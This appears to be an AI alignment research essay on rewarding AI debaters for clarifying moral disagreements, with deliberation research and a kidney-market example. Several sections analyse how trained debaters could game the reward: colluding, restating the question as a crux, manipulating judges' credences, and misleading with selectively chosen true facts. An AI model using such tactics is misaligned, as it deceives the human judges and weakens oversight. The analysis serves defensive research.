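Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five language models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas. Where they had data on people's answers, they mostly kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. In the debates, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds and a third copy judged them. A model could declare a tie when judging, or say that the matter was debatable when answering a question directly.

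The models were usually more neutral when answering questions directly than when judging debates. After debates on moral dilemmas and controversial questions, nearly all of them declared fewer ties than their direct answers would suggest. On the tasks with human data, the judges with the most one-sided verdicts also matched the split in people's opinions least closely.

Radharapu and colleagues found that changing the debaters hardly affected how often a judge declared a tie. They conclude that judges keep the stance they started with, but the share of ties could stay steady even if the winning side changed. The steady verdicts of Carro and colleagues' judge also suggest that judges keep their initial stance.

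Those models are now old, and later ones may behave differently. The experiment also measured neutrality rather than understanding. A model that always favours a kidney market could still learn from a debate to predict what Ana would say. But if its verdict barely depends on the debate, the verdict can't show whether the model learned anything from it.

More capable models seem to rate arguments much as people do. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 debate speeches, each scored by 15 people. Some models agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. The strongest models ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches from older AI systems. They also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters, but the study had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches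 for comparison. The raters judged whether each text was a good opening speech for its side, so the results don't show which speeches would help anyone understand the other side.

Models may be able to do some of the clerical work. In *MoReBench*, GPT-oss-120b, a cheap open model, scored 76 out of 100 for matching an expert's yes-or-no marks, close to the best model's 77. A similar model could check whether a reason on Carla's list repeats an earlier one, with people reviewing a sample of its decisions.

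Replacing Carla with a language model in the prediction test would be harder, because the model may already know most of what a debate could teach her. If it gets 22 of the 24 predictions right from the two-sentence descriptions alone, a debate can raise its score by at most two points. A weaker model would have more room to improve, but it might not follow arguments that Carla would understand.

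Researchers could give the same 40 debates to people and to a model, and compare how much each debate improved their predictions. If the debates that helped people most also helped the model most, the model could screen new debates about kidney sales. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison after training the debaters, who may learn to improve the model's predictions in ways that no longer help people.

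## How could debaters be paid for clarifying, and how could they cheat?

Once an experimenter can measure how much Carla has learned from a debate, they can train debaters to raise that number. But training encourages anything that raises it, including tricks the designer never thought of, and models have already learned to exploit their judges when trained on debate games. A clarification reward therefore needs rules for how much each debater receives, and safeguards against debaters getting it without clarifying anything.

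### One possible protocol

The protocol below combines existing parts, and the combination is untested. In it, Ana and Ben disagree, and Carla wants to know why.

1. Ana and Ben privately record their credences that kidney sales should be legal, which are 0.30 and 0.80. They also give verdicts on a set of payment schemes, some of which the experimenter hides from everyone else.
2. Each debater reads interviews with Ana and Ben and names up to three cruxes, without seeing the other debater's list. The limit stops a debater from naming everything that might matter.
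3. The debaters label each crux as empirical, evaluative, verbal or mixed, and say how someone could check it.
4. Ana and Ben say how likely each crux is to be true, and what their credence in legal sales would be either way. They answer before the debate, so that the debaters can't talk them into treating a minor point as decisive. The experimenter uses the answers to calculate VOI and VOD.
5. The debaters discuss the cruxes in front of all three people. They submit their statements at the same time, because speaking last is an advantage, and each can question a saved copy of the other.
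6. Ana and Ben record their credences again. Carla predicts their verdicts on the hidden schemes.
7. The experimenter pays the debaters.

The reward could depend on how much of the disagreement between Ana and Ben the cruxes explain, how accurate the labels turn out to be, and how much Carla's predictions improve. Her predictions should probably count most. Ana and Ben gave their verdicts before the debate, so the debaters can't change the answers she is tested on. The debaters don't have to defend a side, and they aren't rewarded for which side Ana or Ben ends up on.

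The closest training experiments may come from outside debate. *CruxBench* cites a 2024 paper by Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi that uses expected information gain, another name for VOI, to improve the questions language models ask. *CruxBench* describes such research as dealing with closed, simulated tasks, such as booking a flight. When a task has a fixed list of possible answers, a program can work out how many of them a question would rule out, but nobody can write such a list for the kidney dispute.

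### Dividing the reward between two debaters

The simplest rule gives both debaters the same reward, based on how much Carla improves. This encourages them to build on each other's points but gives them no reason to expose each other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues had the same worry about rewarding both debaters for honesty.

Elasky and colleagues used a partly cooperative format for reviewing code. One model writes a program and another assesses whether it is correct. Under their instructions, both can win if the program is correct and the second model agrees, and both can lose if it is wrong and the second model misses the fault. A training version could give no reward for agreement and penalize both models if they agreed on a faulty program. This is feasible for code because running the program on test cases reveals many faults. A bad account of the kidney dispute is harder to catch.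 Carla's predictions may reveal it, but only if the hidden schemes cover whatever the account left out.

Another option is to pay each debater for what it adds. This takes several groups of judges, since Carla can't unread a statement. Suppose judges who read only the first debater's statements get 3 more predictions right than before, judges who read only the second's get 2 more, and judges who read both get 4 more. The first debater then adds 2 to what judges would have learned from the second alone, and the second adds 1. The rules would pay as follows:

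| | First debater | Second debater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

Paying debaters for their marginal contributions encourages them to say different things, sometimes too strongly. Suppose either debater alone could raise scores by 3 by explaining the main crux. If both explain it, neither adds anything to what the other achieved, so neither earns anything. A debater that expects its opponent to name the main crux would do better to talk about something else. Marginal payments can also be too high when statements are useful only in combination. If each debater explains half of every point, judges might gain nothing from either one alone and 4 from both. Each debater would then add 4, and the experimenter would pay 8 for a gain of 4. The Shapley value avoids both problems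 because its payments always add up to the total gain.

These rewards would be noisy, though. If individual gains vary as much as in the previous section's invented trial, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and each group has five judges, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 2.3 predictions. That is more than either debater's marginal contribution. Training can average out the noise over thousands of debates, but each debate would need 15 judges.

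A third rule is a contest in which the debater with the better crux gets the whole reward. The supply crux has a VOD of 0.46 and the seller crux has −0.10, so the debater that named supply would win. The contest is zero-sum, like the original debate game, so each debater gains by exposing the other's bad cruxes. But it handles joint cruxes badly. In the facilitator's conversation, Ana would have accepted payment only if it increased supply and the sellers also had other options. If each debater named one of these conditions, neither crux would score well, even though together they explained her view.

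It might be best to hold a contest for the cruxes and then reward each debater for its contribution to Carla's improvement, measured by Shapley value. The contest would keep the debaters critical of each other, and the Shapley reward would give the loser a reason to keep explaining.

### Cruxes that restate the question

A debater could tell Ana and Ben that their disagreement depends entirely on whether a just society would allow kidney sales. Ana's credence in that claim is 0.30, the same as her credence that sales should be legal, because it is practically the same claim. Learning the answer would make her certain whether sales should be legal, so the VOI of this crux is her entire uncertainty, 0.881 bits, which is the highest score any crux can get. The seller crux, which would teach her something, scores 0.147 bits.

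VOD has the same weakness. Ana and Ben would agree completely if they both knew what a just society would allow, so the restated question removes all of their disagreement. The supply crux removes 95% of it, or 0.46 out of 0.485 on VOD's scale, which isn't the simple gap between their credences.

Forecasting has a partial defence against this. *CruxBench* asks for cruxes that resolve within a 30-day window, and each window closes at least three days before the main question resolves. A crux that repeated the main question would usually not resolve before its window closed. The kidney question never resolves, so cruxes about it can't be given such a deadline.

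The experimenter could ban words like "just" and "should" from cruxes, although banning too many moral words can make a real dispute impossible to state. Ana's and Ben's credences can also help identify cruxes that restate the question. For such a crux, each person's credence in the crux is about the same as their credence in the main claim, and their conditional credences are close to 0 and 1. But some good cruxes have the same pattern. For example, someone who thinks only valid consent matters would give similar numbers for "people in debt can validly consent to selling a kidney".

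So the experimenter shouldn't reject these cruxes automatically. They could ask the debater for another crux that the suspicious one depends on, and reward only that. For the claim about consent, a debater might ask whether a choice can be free when the alternative is losing one's home, which Ana and Ben can test on particular cases. For the claim about a just society, the debater would have to name supply, consent or something else it should have named in the first place.

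### Passing off a value dispute as a factual one

*CruxBench* gives no credit for cruxes that can't be settled, so that models aren't rewarded for asking vague questions. In a moral debate, the same rule would discourage debaters from proposing cruxes about values.

Without the rule, however, a debater could claim that the dispute depends on whether a legal market would, over a century, make people care less about each other. That claim is empirical, and Ana might say it matters a great deal to her, but nobody could check it in time to help her.

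One remedy is to have the debater predict how far apart Ana and Ben will be when they assume the same facts. Suppose it labels their dispute as mostly factual and predicts that they will be only 0.10 apart if they both assume that payment raises supply. The experimenter asks them to assume this and finds that they are still 0.40 apart. The error is 0.30, so the experimenter deducts its square, 0.09, from the reward, which penalizes the debater for exaggerating the role of facts.

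Elasky and colleagues similarly recommend that training for debates about code and logic reward critics for "falsifiable checks, not generic disagreement". They suggest rewarding independent tests, the smallest example that shows a mistake, and clear statements of the premise that would change the verdict, which is close to a crux.

Elasky and colleagues based this advice on how existing models behaved, and did not train any models on it. Some critics in their study invented faults. On code, between 3.0% and 10.7% of critics' decisions were objections to correct programs. On visual puzzles, where the solver has to infer a rule from worked examples, only 0.8% to 1.7% of decisions were false objections. They suggest that a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge who isn't running it, while a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several examples. Moral arguments are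 probably more like the code, because a debater can easily invent an objection that sounds reasonable.

The moral equivalent of a small counterexample is a pair of schemes that differ in one feature, like the pairs used earlier to test a stated crux. A debater that says Ana's objection is about debt should have to predict her verdict on each scheme. If it can't make any such prediction, it hasn't said much about her view.

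Elasky and colleagues also found that weaker judges often summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, one judge model did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. These figures come from a language model's reading of the transcripts, which no human checked. Still, they are a reason to test Carla with new cases, since she could write an excellent summary by copying the debaters' claims. Elasky and colleagues would also let critics agree, and let judges conclude that neither side has supported its claims. Both would be useful here, because a debater that must always disagree will sometimes have to invent a crux.

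### Changing minds without informing anyone

If the reward is the KL divergence of Ana's new credence from her old one, a debater who moves her from 0.30 to 0.90 receives 1.15 bits, whether it used sound evidence or a touching story about one patient. That reward is larger than her initial uncertainty. A rational judge who starts at 0.30 can reach 0.90 at most one time in three, because otherwise her average credence afterwards would be above 0.30. A debater that moves her that far in most debates is therefore doing something other than informing her.

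Rewarding debaters for the fall in entropy isn't a good alternative. They would still receive 0.412 bits for the move to 0.90, and they would learn to withhold good evidence that would move Ana from 0.30 to 0.50, since showing it to her would reduce their reward by 0.119 bits.

People had noticed the dangers of paying someone to change your mind before anyone proposed rewarding clarification. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger recalls Katja Grace's proposal "How to buy a truth from a liar", which would reward a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that it wouldn't work, because a liar who thinks ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more money.

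KL divergence removes some of this incentive. Moving Ana's credence from 0.30 to 0.60 and then to 0.90 earns 0.28 and 0.33 bits, about 0.60 in total, compared with 1.15 bits for moving it in one step. But it also rewards reversals. Suppose ten equally good studies have examined whether payment raises supply, and five found that it does. Carla, who starts at 0.50, doesn't know this. One debater shows her three of the positive studies. If each one doubles her odds, her credence rises to about 0.89, which earns 0.50 bits. The other debater then shows her three negative studies, which brings her back to 0.50 and earns 0.67 bits. Together, the debaters earn 1.17 bits for no net change in Carla's credence.

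Rewarding debaters only for the difference between Carla's first and last credences would mean they earned nothing for this round trip. They would still have a reason to split up an argument, because people don't respond to evidence as the theory assumes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A debater might therefore move Carla further with ten weak points than with one strong point worth as much as all ten together.

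### Paying a debater for surprises

Hubinger's own proposal replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary. The predictor predicts what Ana will think at the end. The adversary then writes an argument meant to move her view as far as possible from that prediction. The predictor sees the argument and predicts again, and the two repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.

For example, the predictor might start by predicting that Ana will end up at 0.30. The adversary shows her strong evidence that payment doesn't lower supply, which moves her to 0.75. The adversary earns a reward for the surprise, and the predictor loses points for its error. The adversary next argues that sellers end up worse off, which moves her to 0.55. After enough training on similar cases, the predictor accounts for both arguments from the start and predicts 0.55. Hubinger compares its prediction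 to a market price that already reflects everything anyone could do to change it.

Hubinger requires the adversary to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its reward for the current step. This should lead it to present everything that supports its case at once instead of releasing information slowly. He thinks developers could check for myopia more easily than they could check that an ordinary debater isn't planning beyond the current debate. But this is an argument about how training might go, and he calls for experiments to test the approach.

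A clarification reward could count only changes in the judge's credence that a predictor didn't expect. Suppose a debater has a story that raises any judge's credence by 0.20, whatever the facts. The predictor would learn to expect the increase, so the story would stop being rewarded. The estimator in prover-estimator debate plays a somewhat similar role. However, the prediction would then include the story's effect, so manipulation would still influence the answer. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and hopes that letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself will expose lies.

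He would also discard the adversary after training and use only the predictor. That suits someone who wants to know what Ana would think after hearing every argument. Carla needs the arguments themselves, so a designer helping her would train one predictor for Ana and another for Ben, and keep the arguments that most changed each predictor's forecasts. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to systems of several language models and presents it as an alternative to debate, but it aims to elicit honest beliefs rather than to explain why two people disagree.

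### A warning sign for unjustified changes of mind

Even if nobody is rewarded for moving Ana's credence, its movement can reveal problems. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of whether people's changes of mind are consistent with rational updating. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer or what evidence people saw, so it can be used on moral credences, as long as these behave like probabilities.

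The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. If the credences are c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, it is

(c₁ − c₀)² + (c₂ − c₁)² + …

Uncertainty is c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.50. For a rational judge, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a judge like this who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be growing more certain.

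Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and starts with a credence of 0.25 that both will be heads. If the first is tails, her credence drops to 0, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her credence rises to 0.50, and the second toss takes it to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in her uncertainty from 0.25 × 0.75 to zero.

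For a single change in credence from c to c′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2c − 1)(c − c′). A rational judge can't predict which way she will next change her mind, so c − c′ averages zero whatever her current credence, and so does the whole expression. The expression is positive when a credence moves towards 0.50 and negative when it moves away. A positive average means the judges have moved more than they should, which Augenblick and Rabin call excess movement.

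The table applies the test to some made-up debates:

| What happens to the judges | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence moves half from 0.30 to 0.10 and half from 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| A story moves everyone from 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Three positive studies, then three negative ones, move everyone from 0.50 to 0.89 and back | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
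| A story moves everyone from 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| A story moves half from 0.30 to 0.50 and half from 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The test clears the first debate and flags the next two. It misses the last two, even though no rational group of judges would all move the same way. Augenblick and Rabin point out that it can never detect a mistake in updating from 0.50, because 2c − 1 is then zero. This is a serious gap for moral debates, since many judges with no firm view will start there. In the final row, the excess among judges who start at 0.30 cancels the deficit among those who start at 0.70. Researchers should also check whether the judges' average credence has changed, a simpler check that catches both cases.

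A deficit, where movement is smaller than the fall in uncertainty, can also be a warning. Suppose a debater flatters everyone, moving judges from 0.30 to 0.10 and from 0.70 to 0.90. Movement is 0.04 but uncertainty falls by 0.12, so the judges have become much more certain than they should have.

An experimenter can learn very little from a single debate. Under the simplest version of the test, a rational judge who starts at 0.50 could have up to a 5% chance of a total movement of 5, equivalent to 20 swings between 0.25 and 0.75. A tighter proof lowers this figure to about 2. Augenblick and Rabin therefore prefer to average over many changes of mind, and advise using the averaged version only when total movement is at least 3. If a typical debate moves a judge's belief by 0.20, reaching 3 takes 75 debates.

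Some excess movement is also normal. Augenblick and Rabin analysed more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, though presumably nobody was manipulating most of the forecasters. So the experimenter should compare the debate's judges with people who read a balanced summary, and worry if the debate produces much more excess movement than the summary.

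Careless reporting also produces excess movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to language-model agents, shows that random errors in reported beliefs can make a rational agent appear to overreact. If Ana's reports are typically off by 0.05, these errors add an average of 0.005 to her measured movement with each new report. Recording her credence after each of eight statements would add 0.04, as much as a real change from 0.30 to 0.50. The experimenter can estimate this error by asking her twice with nothing to read in between, or avoid most of it by asking only at the start and end.

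### Misleading people with true facts

A debater can mislead Carla without saying anything false. In economics, Bayesian persuasion is the problem of influencing what a rational person does by choosing what information they receive.

Suppose Carla has a credence of 0.30 that a payment scheme would raise supply, and will recommend the scheme if her credence reaches 0.50. A debater that wants her recommendation can choose the design of a pilot study, but has to report the result honestly. It chooses a lenient design, in which the pilot always succeeds if the scheme works and succeeds three times in seven if it doesn't. The chance of success is 0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7, or 0.60. Carla knows all this, so a success raises her credence to exactly 0.50, and a failure lowers it to 0. She therefore recommends the scheme 60% of the time, although it works only 30% of the time.

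Carla has made no mistake, so neither check on her credences would find a problem. Her average credence stays at 0.30, and movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.06. But a clarification reward gives the debater less reason to choose the lenient pilot than a win reward does. A debater rewarded for informing Carla would choose a perfect pilot, which would have a VOI of 0.881 bits, over the lenient one, which has 0.281.

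The reward offers less protection when the debater already knows the facts and chooses which ones to mention. The debater that showed Carla three positive studies out of ten said nothing false. She would go from 0.50 to 0.89 if she assumed the three were typical, but would hardly change her mind if she knew how the debater had selected them. An opponent can help by showing her the negative studies, but only if it knows about them and gains by mentioning them. The experimenter could also require both debaters to submit every source they found before the debate, and let Carla see how many each one left out. This works better for studies than for moral considerations, because nobody can count all the reasons for and against selling a kidney.

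A debater could also distort Carla's picture of Ana by quoting only the parts of Ana's interview that mention supply. Every quotation would be accurate, but Carla would still be wrong about every hidden scheme in which Ana's concern about desperate sellers was decisive. Her score would show this if the experimenter had varied supply and desperation separately.

### When both debaters gain from cheating

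An opponent guards against cheating only if it gains by exposing the other debater. If the debaters share a reward, they might both name supply as the crux, approve each other's labels and declare the matter resolved. They could also coach Carla for her test by teaching her a simple rule. In the invented trial, "Ana says no and Ben says yes" was right 16 times out of 24, even though it explains their dispute poorly. The experimenter should therefore reward only results that beat such rules.

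Debaters can collude without communicating. Two copies of one model may settle on the same trick because training rewarded both for it. They may also overlook the same crux. A contest discourages deliberate collusion, but it can't make a debater point out a crux that both have missed.

One safeguard is a third model rewarded only for finding cruxes that both debaters missed. Ana and Ben would give conditional credences for each crux it adds, and its reward would be that crux's VOD. The model should preferably come from a different developer, so that it is less likely to share the debaters' blind spots. It would have its own reasons to cheat and could restate the verdict like the debaters, so the same rules would have to apply to it.

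Ana and Ben could also read the debaters' account and say what it left out. They might be wrong about their own reasons, so the experimenter would test any omission with changed cases before fining the debaters for it. Testing takes time, so the experimenter might check only a random sample of debates. If the experimenter checked one debate in 20, the fine would have to be more than 20 times what the debaters gained by cheating, even if every check caught them.

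## What use is a clearer disagreement if nobody changes their mind?

Even if the payment protocol works as intended, a critic could fairly ask what anyone has gained. Ana and Ben would learn that they disagree about supply and about whether people in debt can validly consent, and Carla could predict both of their verdicts on new schemes, but Ana would still oppose kidney sales and Ben would still support them.

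### The case against stopping at clarity

Knowing what would settle a dispute doesn't settle it. If Ana and Ben disagree about supply, someone still has to run a study. No study will resolve a disagreement about consent. The forecasters who argued about AI risk came to understand each other well, but their views barely moved closer together.

Meanwhile, some law has to apply. If a legislature can't decide, the ban stays in place, which is the outcome Ana wants. So a debate without a verdict isn't neutral in its effects, even if both debaters were fair.

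The critic can also object to clarification as a way of training AI systems. A model trained only to clarify gives no opening answer for developers to use, unlike a debater in the original game. It would earn the same reward whether its unstated answer was a ban or an open market, so this training would not teach it to draft a good policy on donor payments if a hospital later asked for one.

Finally, some views don't deserve a careful hearing. Suppose a third person in the dispute thinks kidney sales are fine because poor people's health matters less. A debater rewarded for explaining each side would look for the best statement of that view too, and could make it seem more respectable than it is.

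Political scientists who study deliberation (organised discussion before a public decision) have good answers to the complaints that cruxes stay unsettled and that there is no verdict. They have less to say about the complaints concerning training and bad views.

### Agreeing about what is in dispute

People can agree about the shape of a disagreement without agreeing on the answer. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, call this meta-consensus and distinguish three forms:

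- Normative meta-consensus means that people accept each other's values as legitimate, though they may rank them differently. Ana grants that saving patients matters, and Ben grants that protecting poor people from pressure matters.
- Epistemic meta-consensus means that people accept each other's disputed beliefs as credible and relevant. Ben thinks Ana is wrong about supply, but can see why a reasonable person would believe it.
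- Preference meta-consensus means that people agree on which options are worth considering, or on how to compare them.

Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. They describe three groups:

| | Most important value | Belief about the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | Needs of the local community | It benefits the community | Keep it |
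| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It benefits the environment | Keep it |

Optimists and Preservationists put the same value first but disagree about whether the road harms the forest, so evidence could lead them to agree. Pragmatists and Optimists both want to keep the road open, but for different reasons. A debater who clarified the dispute well might divide them, because Optimists would probably want to close the road if they learned that it harms the forest.

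Before a jury of 12 citizens discussed the road, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted the road closed. The jurors had begun to take more seriously the claim that any open road would lead to further development. Clarifying a dispute can therefore change minds, and it moved this group to one end of the range of options instead of to a compromise.

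A harder case comes from Colorado, where 60 to 70 people met repeatedly to advise the state on HIV policy. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians thought it was entirely a moral one. Neither side persuaded the other, but they eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views. They recommended both moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, though each side still objected to one of these measures.

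So people can reach a decision without resolving the moral dispute behind it. The agreement was fragile, though. Afterwards, an argument about whether being gay is a choice threatened to escalate, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home. One mediated case also can't show how often this works. People who enter mediation usually fear what will happen if they don't agree, and Ana has no such fear while the ban is in force.

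### Measuring whether a disagreement makes sense

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), developed by Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri, is a way to measure meta-consensus in a group. It compares how far people agree on the considerations with how far they agree on what to do:

1. Before and after a discussion, each person privately rates about 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a few policies.
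2. For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings and another between their rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the opposite order.
3. They take the difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign, and average it over all pairs.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the index as

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average difference).

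A score of 1 means each pair disagrees about policy exactly as much as about the considerations. Flechtner gives the lowest score as −1, but this formula goes as low as −3 when two people agree completely on the considerations and rank the policies in opposite orders. Other versions scale the difference differently, so scores can't be compared across versions.

In a made-up example, Ana and Ben are joined by Dina, who wants an open market but thinks the state should never buy organs. They rank five policies:

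| | Ana | Ben | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all payments | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Repay donors' expenses | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Give donors non-cash benefits from the state | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Pay donors through a public agency | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Allow an open market | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of policies and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For Ana and Ben, S is 16 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 28, so the correlation is 1 − 168/120 = −0.4. Suppose nobody changes their ranking during a debate, but their ratings of the considerations change:

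| | Correlation on policies | On considerations, before | On considerations, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Ana and Dina | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Ben and Dina | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Before the debate, the average difference is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4, and DRI is 0.2. Ana and Ben give the statements similar ratings but want very different policies, so their ratings don't explain their dispute. During the debate, they discover that they mean different things by "free consent", and afterwards they rate the statements about consent differently. The average difference falls to 0.1 and DRI rises to 0.8, even though the three agree less than before.

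In *How Deliberation Happens* (2024), Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues calculated DRI for 19 forums on subjects such as climate change and genome editing. It rose in 16 and fell in three, with an average rise of about 0.11. The Bloomfield jury started with one of the lowest scores, −0.07, and reached 0.49. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated gained 0.19 and 0.24, while a group that took the survey twice without deliberating lost 0.12. Forums tended to do better when participants began by working out their own rules for discussion.

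This is the best evidence that people can understand a disagreement better without resolving it. But only two of the studies had a control group, and all 19 forums were in Western countries. Small groups can also score well by luck, so Kreia Umbelino and Veri's (2026) software for calculating the index, *deliberr*, includes a test of whether the links between considerations and preferences could be due to chance.

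DRI would be a risky reward because a group could score 1 even if everyone in it shared the same false belief about supply. A debater could also earn the maximum score by persuading Ana and Dina to adopt all of Ben's opinions. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that conformity on both considerations and preferences would raise the index. They doubt that conformity explains their results, because people answered privately and those who kept disagreeing also became more consistent.

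The score can also rise because dissenters leave. In one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics left when they realised that their views wouldn't prevail, and deliberative reason improved afterwards. An experimenter using DRI should therefore compare the same people before and after deliberation, and treat departures as a warning that a higher score may be misleading.

### How a shared dimension helps a vote

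If Ana, Ben and Dina can't agree, they could vote. Suppose they drop the options of expenses and non-cash benefits and keep the same preferences among the other three:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban | Agency | Open market |
| Ben | Agency | Open market | Ban |
| Dina | Open market | Ban | Agency |

Ana and Dina prefer a ban to the agency, Ana and Ben prefer the agency to an open market, and Ben and Dina prefer an open market to a ban. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If they vote on one pair first and then put the winner against the remaining option, the remaining option will win, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

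Cycles can't occur when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose we order the options by how freely the law lets people sell, from ban to agency to open market. Ana's and Ben's rankings fit this order, but Dina's doesn't, because she puts the middle option last. No other order works either, because whichever option goes in the middle is somebody's last choice.

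Now suppose a debate persuades Dina that what matters most is how free people are to sell, so she moves the agency above the ban. The agency then beats the ban with Ben's and Dina's votes, and beats the open market with Ana's and Ben's. All three still have different first choices. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the middle voter on the line beats every other option, because everyone whose favourite is on one side of it votes with the middle voter against any option on the other side.

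*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation has this effect. It used data from nine deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people ranked the options, read balanced briefings, spent a weekend discussing an issue and questioning experts, and then ranked the options again. For each of 13 issues, the researchers found the line that fitted the largest share of people's rankings and recorded that share. In the example above, that share rises from two-thirds to 1 when Dina changes her ranking.

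The share rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by 0.14 on the seven issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas should meet its electricity needs, and by 0.12 on three that had received somewhat more. It hardly changed (−0.01) on the three most prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, perhaps because people had already settled on how to compare the options. The rise was larger among participants who knew more at the end (0.15) than among those who knew less (0.05), so people probably weren't just copying politicians they liked.

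People didn't come to agree more. A measure of how far they shared a first choice rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues write that the more people disagreed, "the more they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about", but that link is weak, with a correlation of −0.31 across 13 issues. People did change their minds, though, since the option that would beat every other in a majority vote changed on eight issues.

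### When clarity fails

On the three prominent issues, the share of single-peaked rankings fell by 0.11 among participants who knew less at the end. For two of these issues, List and colleagues think this happened mainly because the line that fitted most people changed and many of the less informed participants didn't adopt the new one. A debate that clarifies a dispute for most people may therefore leave others further from the shared framework than when they started.

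*Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, a notice of a 2021 paper by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy, also reports that deliberation doesn't always improve group preferences. List and colleagues measured which option people preferred but not how firmly, so the fall in agreement on first choices doesn't show that deliberation hardened any positions.

Politicians can also manufacture a shared dimension. When Australians voted in 1999 on replacing the Queen with a president chosen by parliament, an alliance of monarchists and people who wanted a directly elected president called the proposal a "politician's republic". Dryzek and Niemeyer think this led voters to compare the options by how elitist they seemed. After a deliberative poll, participants mainly compared the options by how republican or monarchist those options were. AI debaters could do the same to Dina by convincing everyone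 that the only question is how freely people may sell organs. The vote would then work, but her objection to the state buying organs would disappear from the discussion.

Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that adversarial procedures, such as those of American and English courts, may weaken normative meta-consensus by encouraging advocates to deny that the other side's values are legitimate. Debaters rewarded for winning have the same incentive.

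### Whether AI systems can deliberate

Flechtner has applied these measures to AI systems. In 1,980 runs on 12 subjects from real citizens' assemblies, five language-model agents answered the DRI survey twice. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents discussed the subject between the two surveys. The agents ran on models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The agents' discussions scored almost as well as human ones for respect and reasoning. But when the prompt stated the norms of good deliberation, the agents' DRI rose by only about 0.03 more than in runs without discussion, and the 95% confidence interval for that gain includes zero. In the human assemblies, DRI rose by about 0.10. The agents' gain was largest for a practical question about a bridge, and their DRI fell on contested subjects such as policy on begging.

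One reason may be that the agents had little to disagree about. At the start, their survey answers were only about a third as far apart as people's. In a smaller test, Flechtner gave agents different outlooks based on real participants' answers. This made them more diverse than the human groups, but their DRI still didn't improve. They came to agree more on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas human groups converged more on policies. A clarifying debater also has to grant a good point without giving up its side, and *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) cites research in which language models struggled to do this.

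These results count against letting models deliberate on people's behalf. They don't show whether a debate between models can help people deliberate, which is the purpose of a clarification reward. Flechtner accepts that models can be useful tools if people keep the authority to decide what counts as a good reason. Researchers could test whether AI debates help by using the same survey to measure people's DRI before and after they read them.

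Flechtner suggests such a test for the Habermas Machine, a system by Tessler and colleagues that drafts statements for a group and revises them after members rate the drafts. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But people can like a statement because its wording suits everyone, without understanding each other any better. Flechtner also suggests, but has not tried, training models with a reward for consistency between considerations and preferences across several perspectives. This is close to a reward for clarification, but it has the same weaknesses as DRI when used as a target.

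### Which views to admit

Dryzek and Niemeyer would exclude Nazi values and crackpot science from meta-consensus. They also suggest excluding factual claims supported only by research that partisans carried out or paid for. They warn that campaigners against racial discrimination could weaken their cause by accepting racist values as legitimate too early.

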